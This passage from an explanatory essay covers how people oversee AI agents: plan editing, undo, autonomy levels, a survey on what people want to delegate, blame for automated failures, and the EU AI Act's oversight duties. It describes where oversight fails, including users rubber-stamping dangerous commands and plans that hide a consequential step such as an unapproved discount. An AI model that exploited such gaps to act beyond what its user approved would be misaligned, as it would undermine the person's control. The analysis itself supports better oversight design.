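Other designs keep the user in charge by asking for her decisions less often and at more useful points. Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent that Microsoft Research released in 2025, first writes a plan, and the user can add, delete or reword steps before the agent begins. She can also take over the browser while it works and then hand it back. The agent asks for approval before actions that may be hard to reverse.

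If the manager's assistant worked this way, she could delete "offer a 10% discount" before it wrote to the client. But she can edit only what the plan mentions. If the plan says "smooth things over with the client", she may approve it without realising that the assistant plans to offer a discount, and an automated check might then treat her approval as consent to the discount. A plan for shared editing should therefore name every step that she couldn't undo.

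The agent will probably have to propose the steps, since Shao and colleagues found that users mostly asked for the whole result at once. Users broke the work into parts somewhat more often for consequential tasks than for trivial ones, but this rate fell slightly at the highest stakes.

Operator and Manus, the two agents that Shome and colleagues tested, also let users take over the computer. Manus typically outlines its steps, shows its screen live and writes a detailed log with links to intermediate results, while Operator shows less. The amount of communication overwhelmed these beginners, even though a detailed log should make oversight easier. Experienced users might cope better.

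When users can undo an agent's work, they can review the result instead of each step. Claude Code can edit files in the project folder without review partly because programmers can restore earlier versions. Before running a command that might discard unsaved changes, it checks whether there are any. Undo is less useful for messages. An email program can hold a message for half a minute before sending it, but this helps only if the user is looking at the screen. Once a client has read about a discount, withdrawing it may make matters worse.

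Users can also choose how much autonomy to allow. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, whose 2025 proposal Anthropic cites, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work throughout, while an observer only monitors it and can stop it in an emergency. This choice is most useful if it can vary by task. The manager might want to be an observer when the assistant books rooms and an approver when it writes to clients. With a single setting, she has to choose one level for both, and the many sessions with prompts switched off suggest that people often choose the more convenient level.

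### What people want to hand over

Usage records show what people let agents do, which isn't always what they would prefer. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one task from each area, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), by how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task.

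| Area | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Most answers fell between the extremes. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%, but for mental health, 32% wanted it to do nothing. People also disagreed within areas, which the averages don't show. In personal finance, 17% of the answers were "the entire amount" and 19% were "none".

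The question assumes that the AI can do the task, so it comes closer to measuring willingness than most delegation experiments do. Even so, trust in the AI was strongly linked to the answers. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that their lives would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors, although people worried a good deal about privacy in finance and mental health.

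People trusted a human-AI team about as much as a human worker, and trusted both more than an AI alone. Such teams rarely outperform the better partner in experiments, so this trust may come more from the presence of a person than from the team's results.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. They describe the typical preference as "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps some control. One participant wanted the AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", which is almost exactly how LookOut worked. However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final decision. Two-thirds asked for help or collaboration, nearly half asked the AI to do the task itself, and some asked for both. The answers don't show that most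 people want to approve what the AI does, though people may take control for granted and not mention it.

The survey also included only people who had used AI, and most of them viewed it positively, so other Americans might want to hand over less. The average task received fewer than 60 answers, so the results are more reliable for whole areas than for single tasks such as scheduling.

### Who answers for the result

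A person who hands a task to an assistant is still responsible for it. If the assistant offers the client a discount, the client will expect the manager's company to honour it, and the manager's director will ask her why she let it happen. Shneiderman had worried that talk of autonomous agents would lead people to blame the computer. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the nearest human operator instead, even if the operator had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she wrote, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

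One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, the situation Bainbridge had described. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who designed the automation and decided how pilots would train for its failures.

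Approval prompts can create the same problem on a small scale. In the tester study, 910 people approved a dangerous command. If the commands had been real, an employer could have cited those recorded approvals as proof that someone had checked. Automated review removes this misleading evidence, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when the check fails. The user may never have seen the action, and the company that wrote the check has said that it doesn't eliminate risk.

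Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. A calendar assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants generally would.

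An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products such as machinery (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

Article 14 requires oversight that suits a system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but its tester study supports it. The study also suggests that a button for refusing an action isn't enough to make oversight effective. Under Article 14, a developer would have to consider whether people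 can realistically use the button to catch mistakes.

Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This answers part of Elish's concern, because a company can't name an employee as overseer without giving her the means to do the job. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for over-reliance between developers and the organisations that use their systems. The developer can warn people about over-reliance and design better prompts, but the employer decides how many cases each person reviews in a day.

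For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. If both reviewers are inattentive, they can still miss most errors. Two people who each caught 13.6% of errors independently would together catch about 25%, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.
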